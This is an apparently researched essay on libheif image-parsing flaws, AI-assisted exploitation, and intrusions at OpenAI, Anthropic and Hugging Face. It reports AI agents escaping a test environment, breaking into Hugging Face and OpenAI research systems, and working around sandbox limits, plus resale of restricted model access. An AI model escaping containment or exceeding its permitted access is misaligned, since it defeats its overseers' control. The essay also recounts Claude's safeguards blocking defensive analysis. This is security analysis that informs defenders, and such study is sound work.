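Severity scores may have made the older flaws look less urgent than they were. Intruder's *CVE-2026-32741* (2026) lists a score of 7.1 for a flaw that, like the new one, lets an attacker write outside the reserved memory. The score is lower partly because it was calculated as if a person had to open the malicious file. That is reasonable for a program on a laptop, but a server that converts every upload opens the file automatically.

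### A fix for Next.js before a fix for libheif

The Next.js team moved its August security release from the 26th to the 25th when it learned of the libheif flaw. No repaired version of libheif was available, so the team turned off AVIF conversion altogether, which protected sites from this attack while they waited for a fix.

Other users of libheif were worse off. By 27 August, the libheif developers' advisory and the researchers' program demonstrating the overflow were public, but The Hacker News found that the fixed version, 1.23.2, had not been released. It was available by 18 September. For somewhere between two days and about three weeks, anyone could study the flaw while most of the affected products had no fixed library to install.

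The Next.js team probably couldn't have avoided all of this, since attackers could tell from its fix where to look. But the demonstration program could have been held back until the new version of libheif was released. The program only shows that the overflow happens and doesn't run commands, which limits the harm. For the same reason, it doesn't prove Hacktron's claim, in the same advisory, that it ran commands on "multiple applications". The Hacker News noted at the time that nobody outside Hacktron had corroborated that claim.

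Sharp's maintainers accept that the libheif flaws might let an attacker run commands, but only on some Linux systems and "under certain conditions". They rate the problem 8.9, slightly below libheif's own score, because sharp has no networking features and an attacker can reach it only through another program. They also recommend using a build of Node.js (the program that runs JavaScript on servers) that the operating system can load at an unpredictable place in memory. Most Linux distributions provide such a build, but the official Node.js download isn't one.

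### Fortbridge's test on WordPress

Fortbridge, a security testing firm in London, has since shown that an uploaded picture can give control of a server through libheif. *WordPress libheif RCE* (Tiron, 2026), published on 5 October, describes combining a leak of memory contents with a heap overflow to run commands on a server through WordPress, the popular program for building websites.

The result applies to what Tiron calls "exact Ubuntu and Debian stacks", meaning particular combinations of operating system and other software. An exploit for a memory flaw often depends on these details, so one that works on a certain server may only crash another. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *WordPress HEIC Attack Can Trigger Remote Code Execution*, describes the danger as one for servers with vulnerable image-processing software. The fault is in that software rather than in WordPress, so one site can be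 exposed while another with the same version of WordPress is not. By default, WordPress lets only people with a writing or editing role upload pictures, though a site's owner can add features that accept them from anyone.

Tiron most likely used older flaws. The standard libheif packages in Debian 12, the original Debian 13 and Ubuntu 24.04 all predate version 1.22.0, so they wouldn't contain CVE-2026-84383. The leak also resembles CVE-2026-47247. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47247* lists WordPress among the programs where an attacker could use that flaw to recover secrets from a server's memory. If Tiron did use older flaws, Fortbridge's work supports Hacktron's general claim about libheif, but it doesn't confirm Hacktron's reported access at Slack or Meta, or that the newest flaw lets an attacker run commands.

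### How many systems are exposed

The number of exposed installations is unknown, and Hacktron gives no count. In their post on OpenAI, rootxharsh and colleagues write that an application is "highly likely" to be affected if it accepts these picture formats from users. They also list three more tools for building websites, Ruby on Rails, Astro and Gatsby, as part of the research. Hacktron has a commercial interest in a high estimate, and "highly likely" seems too high for Next.js, where AVIF is off by default.

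Counting would be difficult in any case. The number of Next.js or WordPress sites is far too high an estimate, because many never pass these formats to libheif. Counting servers with a Debian or Ubuntu package of libheif would miss the copies that come with sharp and include machines where only the owner opens pictures.

It is also unknown whether criminals have used any of these flaws. GitHub and the Next.js team don't mention attacks in their notices, and Hacktron describes only its own tests. Enginsight lists the GitHub flaw at the 54th percentile on EPSS, which forecasts how likely attackers are to use a flaw in the next month. That is near the middle of all known flaws.

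Serious attackers have used image flaws before. Hacktron cites ForcedEntry and a flaw in the libwebp library, both used in attacks that installed the Pegasus spyware on iPhones without any action by the owner. Administrators can get some help checking their own systems from ELEGANTBOUNCER, a tool that examines files for known exploits. Intruder reproduces a 20 September post announcing that the tool can now look for pictures that use three of the libheif flaws and another with no CVE number. Hacktron's attempts sometimes took thousands of uploads, and a clumsy attacker would probably leave a similar trail in a server's logs.

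### How maintainers and distributions responded

libheif's developers have issued fixes quickly since the summer. By the time Debian adopted 1.23.7 for its development versions, the number had moved on five times from the release that fixed CVE-2026-84383. That is good for people who can install new versions as they appear, and hard on distributions that try to keep one version for years.

Debian's security team was struggling with this before HEIF Heist. When the flaws fixed in 1.22.0 became public, Salvatore reported them to the package's maintainers in a single batch and explained that nobody had yet assessed which older versions each one affected. Debian 13 later moved to libheif 1.23.6, but Debian's *Information on source package libheif* still lists at least seven open issues, most of which are fixed in 1.23.7. The issues have temporary labels instead of CVE numbers, so a scan for CVE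 numbers would miss them.

Ubuntu has kept older versions of libheif and copied fixes into them. Ubuntu's *USN-8683-1* (2026), dated 26 August, announces fixes for two other libheif flaws, one of which might let an attacker run commands on Ubuntu 24.04. For Ubuntu 22.04 and earlier, the fixed packages come through Ubuntu Pro, a subscription that is free for up to five machines. A company with more than five of these older servers has to pay for the fix, upgrade the servers or repair libheif itself. SUSE, another maker of Linux systems, released updates for its long-lived business versions and moved openSUSE Tumbleweed, which always follows the newest software, to libheif 1.23.4.

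## Whether complexity still protects software

The developers of libheif publicly changed the code behind the forum flaw in 2025, and no source reports that anyone used the flaw against a Discourse forum before Hacktron did. Probably few people had the skill to turn it into an attack, and none of them happened to look. This kind of protection, called security through complexity, comes only from the skill and time needed to understand and attack a complicated system.

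Protection through complexity is different from security through obscurity, which relies on a secret design. A secret design stops protecting software once it gets out, but a complicated program can stay hard to attack even when everyone can read its code. libheif and Discourse are open source, so neither had a secret design. OpenAI's login service did, because outsiders can't read its code or run a copy. Venture in Security, a newsletter about the security industry, argues that AI will end the protection from obscurity too. The intrusion is weak evidence for that, since the researchers credit themselves, not Claude, with finding the login flaw.

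Defence in depth puts several barriers in an intruder's way, so that getting past one isn't enough. Someone designs those barriers and can test them. Complexity usually builds up as programmers add features, and nobody decides how much protection it should give or notices when it stops giving any.

### The argument and who made it

*Security Through Effort is Dead*, a blog post from April 2026, argues that new AI models have ended the protection that complexity gave software. People in software had long assumed that the effort of finding a critical flaw in a vast and convoluted system would deter almost any attacker.

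Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, made a similar argument in *The Wall Street Journal* after reading Hacktron's report, according to 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*. Saxe said that the world's software is full of flaws, and that many went unfound because until last year a few thousand people at most had the expertise to find them. AI agents, he said, are now spreading this ability to less skilled people. Trent draws a narrower lesson, that the cost of turning "a known class of native bug into a working exploit" has collapsed.

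Spelled out, the argument has three parts:

1. Many systems with serious flaws stayed safe because attacking them took rare skill and weeks of work.
2. AI makes that work much cheaper.
3. Attackers will therefore exploit flaws that used to cost more than they were worth.

Whether a flaw is worth exploiting depends on money. Vauda, in *Failure got cheap*, takes a simple formula from a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues:

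value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit

Suppose a flaw in a little-known program would let a thief take $10 from each of 1,000 users. The thief would lose money if the exploit cost $30,000 in expert time, but would make $7,000 if it cost $3,000. Carlini and colleagues predicted that cheaper exploits would expose thousands of niche programs that attackers had ignored.

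### How well the break-in fits

Complexity seems to have protected against only half of the attack. The image flaw took rare skill to exploit, but skill mattered less for the sign-on flaw, which the researchers suspected in advance. Other people may have missed the sign-on flaw because they first needed control of a service connected to OpenAI's login, and the forum was off limits to honest testers.

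Complexity also helped the attackers by giving them a dependency to attack instead of Discourse's own code. The long chain of suppliers made the weak spot harder for defenders to see. As Trent puts it, nobody in the chain "owned the decoder as a security boundary".

There is strong evidence, independent of Hacktron, that AI cuts the cost of an attack. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* gives the costs of Heelan's January experiment with a small JavaScript engine. Agents solved most of the challenges in under an hour, and a full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. GPT-5.2 took just over three hours on the hardest challenge and cost about $150, including Heelan's parallel runs. In November the security firm Calif announced a critical flaw in Java, a programming language that about 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies use. *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software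 That Powers the World* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a researcher with a specialized version of GPT-6 found the flaw in an hour and wrote an exploit in two, for less than $200 in tokens. The faulty part of Java does a fairly simple job, converting text into binary data. The flaw probably lasted because nobody had looked hard enough, and cheap AI labour removes that kind of protection too.

Not everyone can openly buy access to AI that makes this work cheaper. 张 reports that Hacktron's first attempts used a special version of Opus 4.8 for qualified security professionals, but doesn't say whether the team had similar access to Opus 5. Criminals can apparently get around such limits. 张 cites the security company ThreatDown, which found accounts with comparable access on sale in online forums for as little as $800.

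The Hacktron case gives little support to Saxe's point about less skilled attackers, because the researchers were experts. According to 张, Pedhapati played this down, describing the team as just three people with Claude and Codex subscriptions. Other cases are more relevant. In *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, Ahmed (2026) describes an amateur who used AI agents. Slashdot's *Experts Expect 'Security Reckoning' As AI Tools Find And Exploit Software Bugs* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that a 26-year-old man in southern China was allegedly behind attacks on at least nine major South Korean banks. These cases suggest that one person can now attack many organisations. They don't necessarily show that the person can exploit difficult flaws, because an amateur with an AI agent may be able to breach many systems through weak passwords and old,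 well-known bugs.

The break-in also provides little evidence about flaws that used not to be worth exploiting, because OpenAI's internal code would have justified months of expert work for a rival or a government even when exploits were more expensive to develop. Cheaper exploits matter more for small companies that were never worth a week of an expert's time.

Vauda notes that Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, offers up to $7 million for a complete attack on an iPhone and up to $3 million for one on Chrome. Vauda thinks these prices show how much money an attacker with cheap AI could make. They also suggest that well-defended products are still hard to break, because competition among sellers ought to have lowered the prices if AI had already made such attacks easy.

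### A worked example

Complexity gives attackers more possible ways in, but it can also add steps before they reach anything valuable. To compare these effects with invented numbers, suppose a product has 100 dependencies, each with a 2% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and an attacker who gets in must complete three more steps.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one usable flaw in 5 dependencies | 1 − 0.98^5 | 10% |
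| At least one usable flaw in all 100 | 1 − 0.98^100 | 87% |
| Three steps, each with a 30% chance of success | 0.3^3 | 2.7% |
| Two steps at 70% and one at 30% | 0.7^2 × 0.3 | 15% |
| Three steps at 70% | 0.7^3 | 34% |
| The same three steps plus a fourth at 5% | 0.7^3 × 0.05 | 1.7% |

The product very probably has an exploitable flaw, but an expert with time to check only five of its 100 dependencies will probably find nothing. Complexity protects the product in this way, and a model that can check all 100 removes most of that protection.

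The steps after entry still help the defender, but much less if AI makes each one more likely to succeed. Raising each step's chance of success from 30% to 70% makes the attack about 13 times as likely to work. AI won't necessarily help equally with every step. In the OpenAI case, Claude mainly helped to find and exploit the image flaw, so the row with two improved steps is a closer comparison than the row with three.

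A low success rate is also less reassuring when attackers don't care whom they hit. Someone who tries an attack with a 2.7% chance of success on 100 similar companies has a 94% chance of getting into at least one.

Long chains of steps can still stop capable models. Vauda describes a test by the UK and US governments' AI evaluation institutes, in which models had to complete 32 steps to get through a simulated network. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, finished about one run in ten. If all the steps were equally hard, a model would need a 93% chance of completing each one to match that rate. US frontier models completed 28.5 steps on average.

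These calculations assume that the chances are independent, but flaws tend to cluster in particular libraries. For instance, Cybersecurity Help's May bulletin *Multiple vulnerabilities in libheif* (2026) lists 22 in that library. When flaws cluster, more products have none, so the chance that a product has at least one is below 87%. In the extreme case, where all 100 dependencies are either flawed together or sound together, the chance is only 2%. But attackers can also use clustering to decide which libraries to search.

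For the later steps, dependence usually helps the attacker. If success at one step guaranteed success at the others, three 30% steps would have a combined chance of 30%, about 11 times the figure in the table. Vauda gives an example from the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One flaw let an agent read files, including source code, where it found a second flaw that let it run commands. The agents also left notes for each other, so they started later attempts with what they had learned from earlier ones.

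### Whether security becomes a contest of spending

Heelan expects that a state or criminal group's attacks will soon be limited more by how many tokens it can process than by how many hackers it employs. This would make security largely a contest of spending. The argument depends on an agent being able to search for a solution without human help and to check quickly and accurately whether it has found one. Exploit writing meets both conditions, because an agent can practise on a private copy of the software and the exploit either works or doesn't.

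Heelan acknowledges that breaking into a live network is different, because the agent has to try things on the real system, where a single mistake can alert the defenders and end the attack. Hacktron avoided much of this risk by working on its own copy of Discourse first. But defenders may not notice such mistakes. Trent reports Hacktron's claim that only Shopify noticed anything during its wider tests of libheif, even though the team sent thousands of malformed pictures and crashed image processors.

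OpenAI's Brockman also thinks in terms of spending, and hopes for a world in which defenders can spend ten times as much computing power as anyone else on securing every piece of software (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI sells computing power, so it would gain from such a world. Still, defenders do have advantages in this contest. The maker of a program can check all of it once and then mostly check what changes, and everyone who installs the program benefits. Each attacker has to pay for a separate search, often without the design notes or help from the people who wrote the code.

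However, those who most need to spend may have the least money. Companies like Meta and Slack can afford a thorough search of libheif, but none owns it, and each may expect somebody else to pay. Vauda notes that Anthropic put $100 million in usage credits behind Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model for defensive work. Such programmes help, provided they reach obscure libraries as well as famous products.

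Vauda's main objection to the spending view is that more attempts don't overcome some barriers. If an attacker can't do one step of an attack at all, trying it a million times won't help. In the government test, Kimi K3 failed in all 41 attempts to make a target run its own commands, while frontier models succeeded in 20 of 41. Spending more on Kimi K3 might well not have helped. But such a barrier may last only until the next model. In August another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, more than doubled its predecessor's score on a benchmark for exploiting flaws.

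Vauda also compares what attackers and defenders spend. Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system in about 1,000 runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total, or about $20 each. OpenAI used three million hours of processor time to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, which outside experts valued at about $7 million. The ratio is 350 to 1, but the two events are unrelated. The OpenBSD flaw could only crash a machine, and the $20,000 doesn't include the cost of breaking into anything. The investigation does show why cheap failures are a problem for defenders, because the agent took some 17,600 actions at Hugging Face, most of which achieved nothing, and investigators had to find the few that mattered.

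### Defenders with the same models

Discourse, Debian or OpenAI could have had Claude check the forum's copy of libheif a few weeks before Hacktron did. The check would have cost little, and they would not have had to write an exploit. This is the best reply to the claim that AI mainly helps attackers, although the defenders would have needed to think of libheif or check every dependency.

AI has made it realistic to check software exhaustively. Techzine reports that Hadrian, a security company in Amsterdam, used ordinary AI models to find hundreds of problems in open-source applications within hours, and that the Dutch government uses a dozen of those applications. Hadrian then released its tool for free. Someone still has to work out which of the problems are real and serious.

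AI has also led to bug fixes. In a forum discussion of *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, one commenter says that Anthropic's researchers used a model available to any customer to find more than 100 crashes in Firefox, which Firefox's developers chose to fix. The commenter also mentions an Apple update with a dozen security fixes credited to Claude. Mozilla and Apple both have many engineers to handle such reports.

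Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* makes the same general point, that AI lets many more attackers and defenders do difficult work. But restrictions on the models don't always favour defenders. Vauda recounts that when Hugging Face tried to use Claude to analyse the attack on it, Claude's safeguards blocked the work because studying an exploit looked too much like launching one. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model it could run on its own machines.

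Defenders usually have the advantage of seeing the code, but that advantage is smaller with open-source software because attackers can read it too. For this reason, Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that open-source libraries inside commercial products will become attackers' favourite targets. It also predicts that AI will soon find flaws in finished programs without their source code. Even then, a service like OpenAI's login would be harder to study because attackers can't copy it.

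### Patches that arrive late or don't work

Finding flaws before attackers do helps only if someone fixes them. The fix already existed but hadn't reached the forum, so more AI scanning of the newest version of libheif would have made no difference.

Bronsdon (2026), in *Time to Exploit is Negative*, interviews Dan Lorenc of Chainguard, who argues that the speed of patching now decides who wins, not the speed of discovery. He says the average time to exploit has gone negative, which normally means that attacks start, on average, before the fix or public warning comes out. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for a long time can pull such an average down, so most attacks don't necessarily start that early. Chainguard has an interest in the argument because it sells software packages that it keeps up to date, though the forum did need that kind of service.

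A quick response gives AI attackers less time. Most of the delay in this case came before the report. Discourse then took two days to fix the problem, according to the researchers, though 张 relays Discourse's statement that it fixed the problem the same day it learned about it.

AI can also write patches, but not yet reliably. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) discusses a study Hoodlet co-wrote, in which about half of the AI-written patches for security flaws failed. A patch is harder to check than an exploit because an exploit has to work only once, while a patch has to stop every version of the attack without breaking anything users rely on. By Heelan's test, attackers can therefore automate their work more easily than defenders can.

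The people who handle reports are also under strain. Forescout, a security company, writes that HackerOne paused bug bounties in early 2026, partly because of the growth of AI-assisted research. The pause must have been partial or brief, since Discourse accepted Hacktron's report through HackerOne in July. A volunteer project that receives a hundred new reports has fewer people to read them, so it may take longer to find the important one.

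The Hacker News (2026) describes Shirudo, a tool for testing whether a temporary shield blocks an attack on a known flaw while letting ordinary requests through. Such a shield can protect a server while its owner waits for a proper fix, but it doesn't help with flaws the owner doesn't know about.

### Barriers that hold after a flaw

Isolation and narrow permissions can limit an attack even when defenders haven't found or fixed the flaw it exploits. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, argues that AI makes these protections more important because attackers no longer need extraordinary skill or luck to find a way in. There is some evidence that layered protections work against AI. A participant in the forum discussion of the Mythos assessment notes that Anthropic got no working remote exploit for Linux and attributed this to the system's defence in depth.

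Some layers of defense hold up better than others as models improve. Most operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable memory addresses, so an attacker has to find it. Trent reports that Opus 4.8 could exploit the image flaw only with this protection turned off, but Opus 5 got past it. The protection makes an attack harder, whereas a strict sandbox blocks access to the forum's data unless the sandbox is flawed or misconfigured.

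Even a strict sandbox blocks only some actions. In Heelan's hardest test, the sandbox prevented GPT-5.2 from starting other programs, but the agent still found a way to complete its task, which was to write a file. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment through an unknown flaw in a component meant to give them controlled access to software packages.

Mistakes in settings often matter more than flaws in the barriers. Vauda explains that the agent at Hugging Face needed two such mistakes to take over a whole machine. One account had permission to create workloads anywhere in the system, and no rule stopped it from giving a workload full access to its host machine. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the takeover. Hugging Face has since limited what its credentials can access and made it harder for a compromised program to get a machine's credentials. Vauda calls these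 changes boring and cheap, and they would have been just as useful against a human attacker.

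## What the intrusion shows about security at AI companies

How serious Hacktron's access was depends on what an attacker would want from OpenAI. AI companies hold several things worth stealing or altering, and access to a code repository helps with some far more than others.

| Target | What an attacker could do with it | Would access to the repository help? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model without supervision | Not directly, if the company stores them elsewhere |
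| Training code | Learn how to build a similar model | Yes, if the repository contains it, and reading is enough |
| Research plans and results | Learn what the company has found or will try next | Partly, though messages and documents are likelier places |
| Users' data | Commit fraud or spy on particular people | Only by changing code that handles the data |
| Control over code | Hide a weakness in a product, or sabotage a model | Yes, if someone accepts the change |

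*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) says that companies consider a model's weights their most sensitive AI asset. Someone who copies them can run the model on private machines, where its maker can't monitor its use or close an account that misuses it. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) points out that the thief could also get around the model's safeguards.

Model weights are bulky, which gives a company some chance of noticing their theft. If a model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, and a thief can send out 10 megabytes a second without attracting attention, copying the model would take about 28 hours. A 10-gigabyte code repository would take about 17 minutes. Limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights therefore helps protect the weights but does little to protect code.

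Training code would be most useful to a rival that already has computing power. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that US officials fear Chinese hackers could use Anthropic's trade secrets to match its models and perhaps surpass them. It isn't public whether the repository that Hacktron reached contains training code. Willison (2025) quotes a former employee who described OpenAI's "giant monorepo" as mostly Python. That would be consistent with training code, since most AI researchers work in Python, but programmers also write many ordinary web services in it.

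Research results can be worth stealing too. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency warned on 2 December that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies seriously threaten current encryption. To benefit from such a discovery, a spy would need only a good description of it, not a model, and employees may well have put that description in a message or a meeting note.

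### From a pull request to a changed product

A malicious change would have had to get much further than Hacktron's pull request did before it affected anyone. OpenAI hasn't published its rules for this repository, but a large software company usually has most of these barriers:

1. Automated tests run on the proposed change. They catch code that breaks something, and are much worse at catching code that works but does harm.
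2. Someone responsible for that part of the code reads the change and approves it.
3. The company builds a new version of the product and often releases it to a small group first.
4. Engineers watch the new version for faults and can reverse the change.

The approval would probably have been the hardest safeguard to get past. Taking over an employee's ChatGPT account let the researchers instruct Codex, but it wouldn't by itself have let them log in to GitHub as a second employee and approve what Codex had written.

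Reviewers could still have missed the change. It would have arrived under a colleague's name, from a tool the colleague was allowed to use, in a repository with more than a million earlier pull requests and issues. Reviewers can't treat every one of those as a possible attack. But the colleague might have noticed a pull request they hadn't asked for, especially if the intruder had to wait a long time for approval.

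For sabotage, then, the researchers had completed the first of several steps. For stealing code, they may already have been at the last one.

### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

Anthropic also had a break-in three months later. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had recently founded Cathedral, the security startup that now works with OpenAI. In October they reported that their AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Unlike Hacktron at OpenAI's forum, they were working under a programme that authorized outsiders to test Anthropic.

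Cathedral's account comes from a draft report that *The Washington Post* reviewed. In less than 12 hours, the agents found a way in through flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic uses for tasks such as administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models. The report presents this as a warning to every American company, since weaknesses in ordinary business software had exposed one of the most advanced companies.

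Anthropic confirmed the break-in but described it as smaller. It said the researchers had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic user account records, but not conversations with Claude, source code or weights. Chowdhary quotes a company representative as saying its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it cut off access the same day. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) adds that Anthropic told federal officials and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

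The two companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible.

Anthropic and Cathedral give similar accounts of the intrusion. Both say that the agents got in through suppliers' software, and neither says that they reached the model weights. But Anthropic's list of departments makes the access sound less significant than it may have been, because Slack messages about advanced models could reveal research plans. Cathedral may overstate the access by invoking national security, since most of what it lists is the kind of thing that any large employer holds.

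The 12-hour figure also needs context, because Anthropic says that Cathedral had spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, its software resisted a capable attacker for longer than its suppliers' did, which is to Anthropic's credit. But an attacker who can't get through a company's own software will naturally try its suppliers next, as Hacktron did when it chose a library inside Discourse.

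Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the *Post*'s invitation. He thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) also reports that he called outside apps connected to company systems an enormous problem for everyone. His assessment seems the fairest available, though Cognition and Anthropic both sell AI coding tools.

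Cathedral had reasons to make the danger sound large. It sells AI security tools to government and business, and 凤凰网 reports that three federal agencies had recently signed contracts with it. Its co-founder Gavin Kliger was previously the Pentagon's chief data officer and, according to Yildirim, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. That dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic also had an obvious interest, which was to make the break-in sound minor.

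凤凰网 reports that an unnamed senior Trump administration official was shocked at how quickly a startup had got into a company whose technology the official compared to nuclear weapons material, and feared that foreign rivals might not be far behind. The fear is reasonable, but the comparison is less so, because no source reports that Cathedral got near the technology the official had in mind.

### Earlier breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic

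OpenAI had a serious breach well before AI agents could do this kind of work. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) recounts how a hacker got into the company's internal messaging and took details of its technology. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI. It did not think the hacker was working for a foreign government. *The New York Times* broke the story in July 2024.

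After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager at OpenAI, sent the board a memo saying the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. The company told the *Times* that the memo wasn't the reason, and *The Information* reported that he was fired over an alleged leak to journalists.

Anthropic's suppliers had also caused security problems before October. In April 2026, unauthorized users got access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces this to a breach at Mercor, which followed one at LiteLLM. LiteLLM had allegedly relied on fake security credentials from its supplier Delve. According to VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s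 restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*, Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the problem had spread further.

Using a restricted model is less serious than stealing it. As long as the weights stay on machines the company controls, it can cut off the intruders once it finds them.

| Intrusion | Way in | Time taken | What the intruders reached | What they reportedly didn't reach |
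|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Morris gives no details | Morris gives no details | Internal messages about OpenAI's technology | Morris gives no details |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | A supplier's systems | Not known | Use of a restricted model | Anthropic's core systems |
| OpenAI, July 2026 (Hacktron) | The forum, then OpenAI's sign-on flaw | Under 72 hours | Employees' accounts and a private repository | No source reports access to weights |
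| Anthropic, October 2026 (Cathedral) | Suppliers' business software | Under 12 hours, after days of failed attempts elsewhere | Salaries, transcripts, Slack messages and basic account records | Conversations with Claude, source code and weights |

The three intrusions of 2026 all began with a supplier. Hacktron's is the only one of the four in which the intruders reportedly reached a company's source code, and the only one that depended on a flaw in the AI company's own login system. So OpenAI can't blame a supplier as easily as Anthropic can.

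Anthropic also seems to have done better at detection. It noticed some of Cathedral's activity on its own, while no source reports that OpenAI noticed Hacktron before the researchers wrote to it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers reported the flaw within hours of taking over the forum. But they entered employees' accounts several hours after that first report, and no source reports that OpenAI detected this either.

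### What the companies have promised

The best-known standard for AI companies' security covers only the weights. It was written by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that has long worked on US national security. Its five levels measure how well a company protects its weights from theft or tampering, by digital or physical means. According to Faisal, a company at level 3 can keep out criminal groups and other attackers not backed by a government. Levels 4 and 5 are for defending against states.

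On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below level 3. Faisal says the report relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters couldn't verify it. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact level, since outsiders may miss both defences and weaknesses.

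But Anthropic's own statements support the broader point. In a risk report in August, the company said its security wasn't good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its safeguards. It added that no leading developer met the standard it had in mind.

Faisal does not rate Google DeepMind. The 2025 version of the company's safety framework also set security levels mainly by how well they would prevent theft of the weights.

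OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) makes broader promises. It describes continuous simulated attacks by an outside firm, SpecterOps, on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. For future projects such as the Stargate data centres, it promises secure supply chains and "zero-trust" designs, in which a system checks every request instead of trusting whatever comes from inside the network. It describes a duty to protect users' data as well as the company's own secrets, but doesn't mention the forum.

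Staff accounts and the login service clearly fall within that promise. The announcement came 16 months before Hacktron found the sign-on flaw, so either the simulated attacks missed it, OpenAI introduced it later, or the company knew about it and hadn't yet fixed it. OpenAI could have kept its promise to continue testing and still had this flaw, because the announcement sets no level of protection that the company must reach.

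RAND's levels are more precise, but a company could reach a high one and still lose a great deal, because staff accounts, forums and suppliers count only if an attacker could use them to get at the weights. An intruder could read every employee's messages and copy the training code without lowering the rating, as long as they had no route to the weights. Hacktron's success is therefore not evidence that OpenAI falls short of level 3.

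Secrets can also leak without a computer intrusion. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room. Yildirim reports that the FBI is exploring whether the engineer meant to offer information to the Saudi government. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Such a device could capture discussions of research plans, but not model weights.

The Hacktron case raises a problem for any scale that sorts attackers by who they are. Anthropic's risk report associates new chains of unknown flaws with states. Hacktron built a similar chain with three people and less than $3,000 of AI use, although one of the two flaws already had a fix. If small groups can now do this, a company that plans only for ordinary criminals may underestimate what those criminals can do. States would still have advantages that Hacktron lacked, such as recruiting employees,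 tampering with equipment and waiting for years.

### Whether the companies could stop a state

CBS News presents the Hacktron case as evidence of how vulnerable the leading AI companies are. Its reasoning is that if three people in India could get into employees' accounts in three days, a government with hundreds of hackers could do the same. Governments also have access to the same kind of tools. Chowdhary notes that Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations.

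This reasoning holds for the accounts and repository that Hacktron reached, which a competent state could very probably have got into as well. It doesn't extend to the weights, because no one has shown how to get to them from that repository. A spy would also have to stay hidden for longer than Hacktron did and avoid anything as visible as a pull request.

Some former US officials reach the same conclusion without relying on Hacktron. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, told the *Financial Times* that neither was fully at level 3 and that this was far below what they would need to defend against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies' spending on protecting their technology doesn't match what they say about its risks, and that governments should require them to do more.

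One reason to be less alarmed is that such flaws are widespread. Stamos makes this point about suppliers, and Brockman, of OpenAI, writes that AI has made longstanding gaps, from old bugs to forgotten permissions, easier to find. Hacktron's claims about Slack and Meta also suggest that the problem is widespread. An outsider trying to show that banks or hospitals had weak security could probably find a similar chain of flaws.

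That is a good reason not to single out OpenAI for carelessness, but it doesn't make the risk acceptable. A state has much more reason to attack a company with a leading AI model than to attack most others. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of Strider, which sells intelligence on such threats, as saying that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to take the threat seriously, since both have hired people from US intelligence agencies.

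OpenAI fixed the flaw within about 14 hours, which was a good response. But a spy wouldn't have reported the flaw, so OpenAI would have had to notice the intrusion by itself. The Hacktron case gives no reason to think that it would have done so quickly.

The fact that the researchers didn't reach any weights is similarly weak reassurance, because they stopped voluntarily. Brockman gives some separate evidence about OpenAI's inner defences, writing that the agents that broke into Hugging Face also penetrated OpenAI's research infrastructure. The agents started inside a test environment, which an outside attacker would first have to reach, so the two cases together don't show a complete route from the forum to the weights. But they make it harder to assume that the defences beyond the repository would have held.

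These companies probably couldn't reliably stop a determined state. Anthropic's admission is better evidence of this than anything Hacktron did, because Anthropic knows its own defences and had an incentive to describe them favourably.
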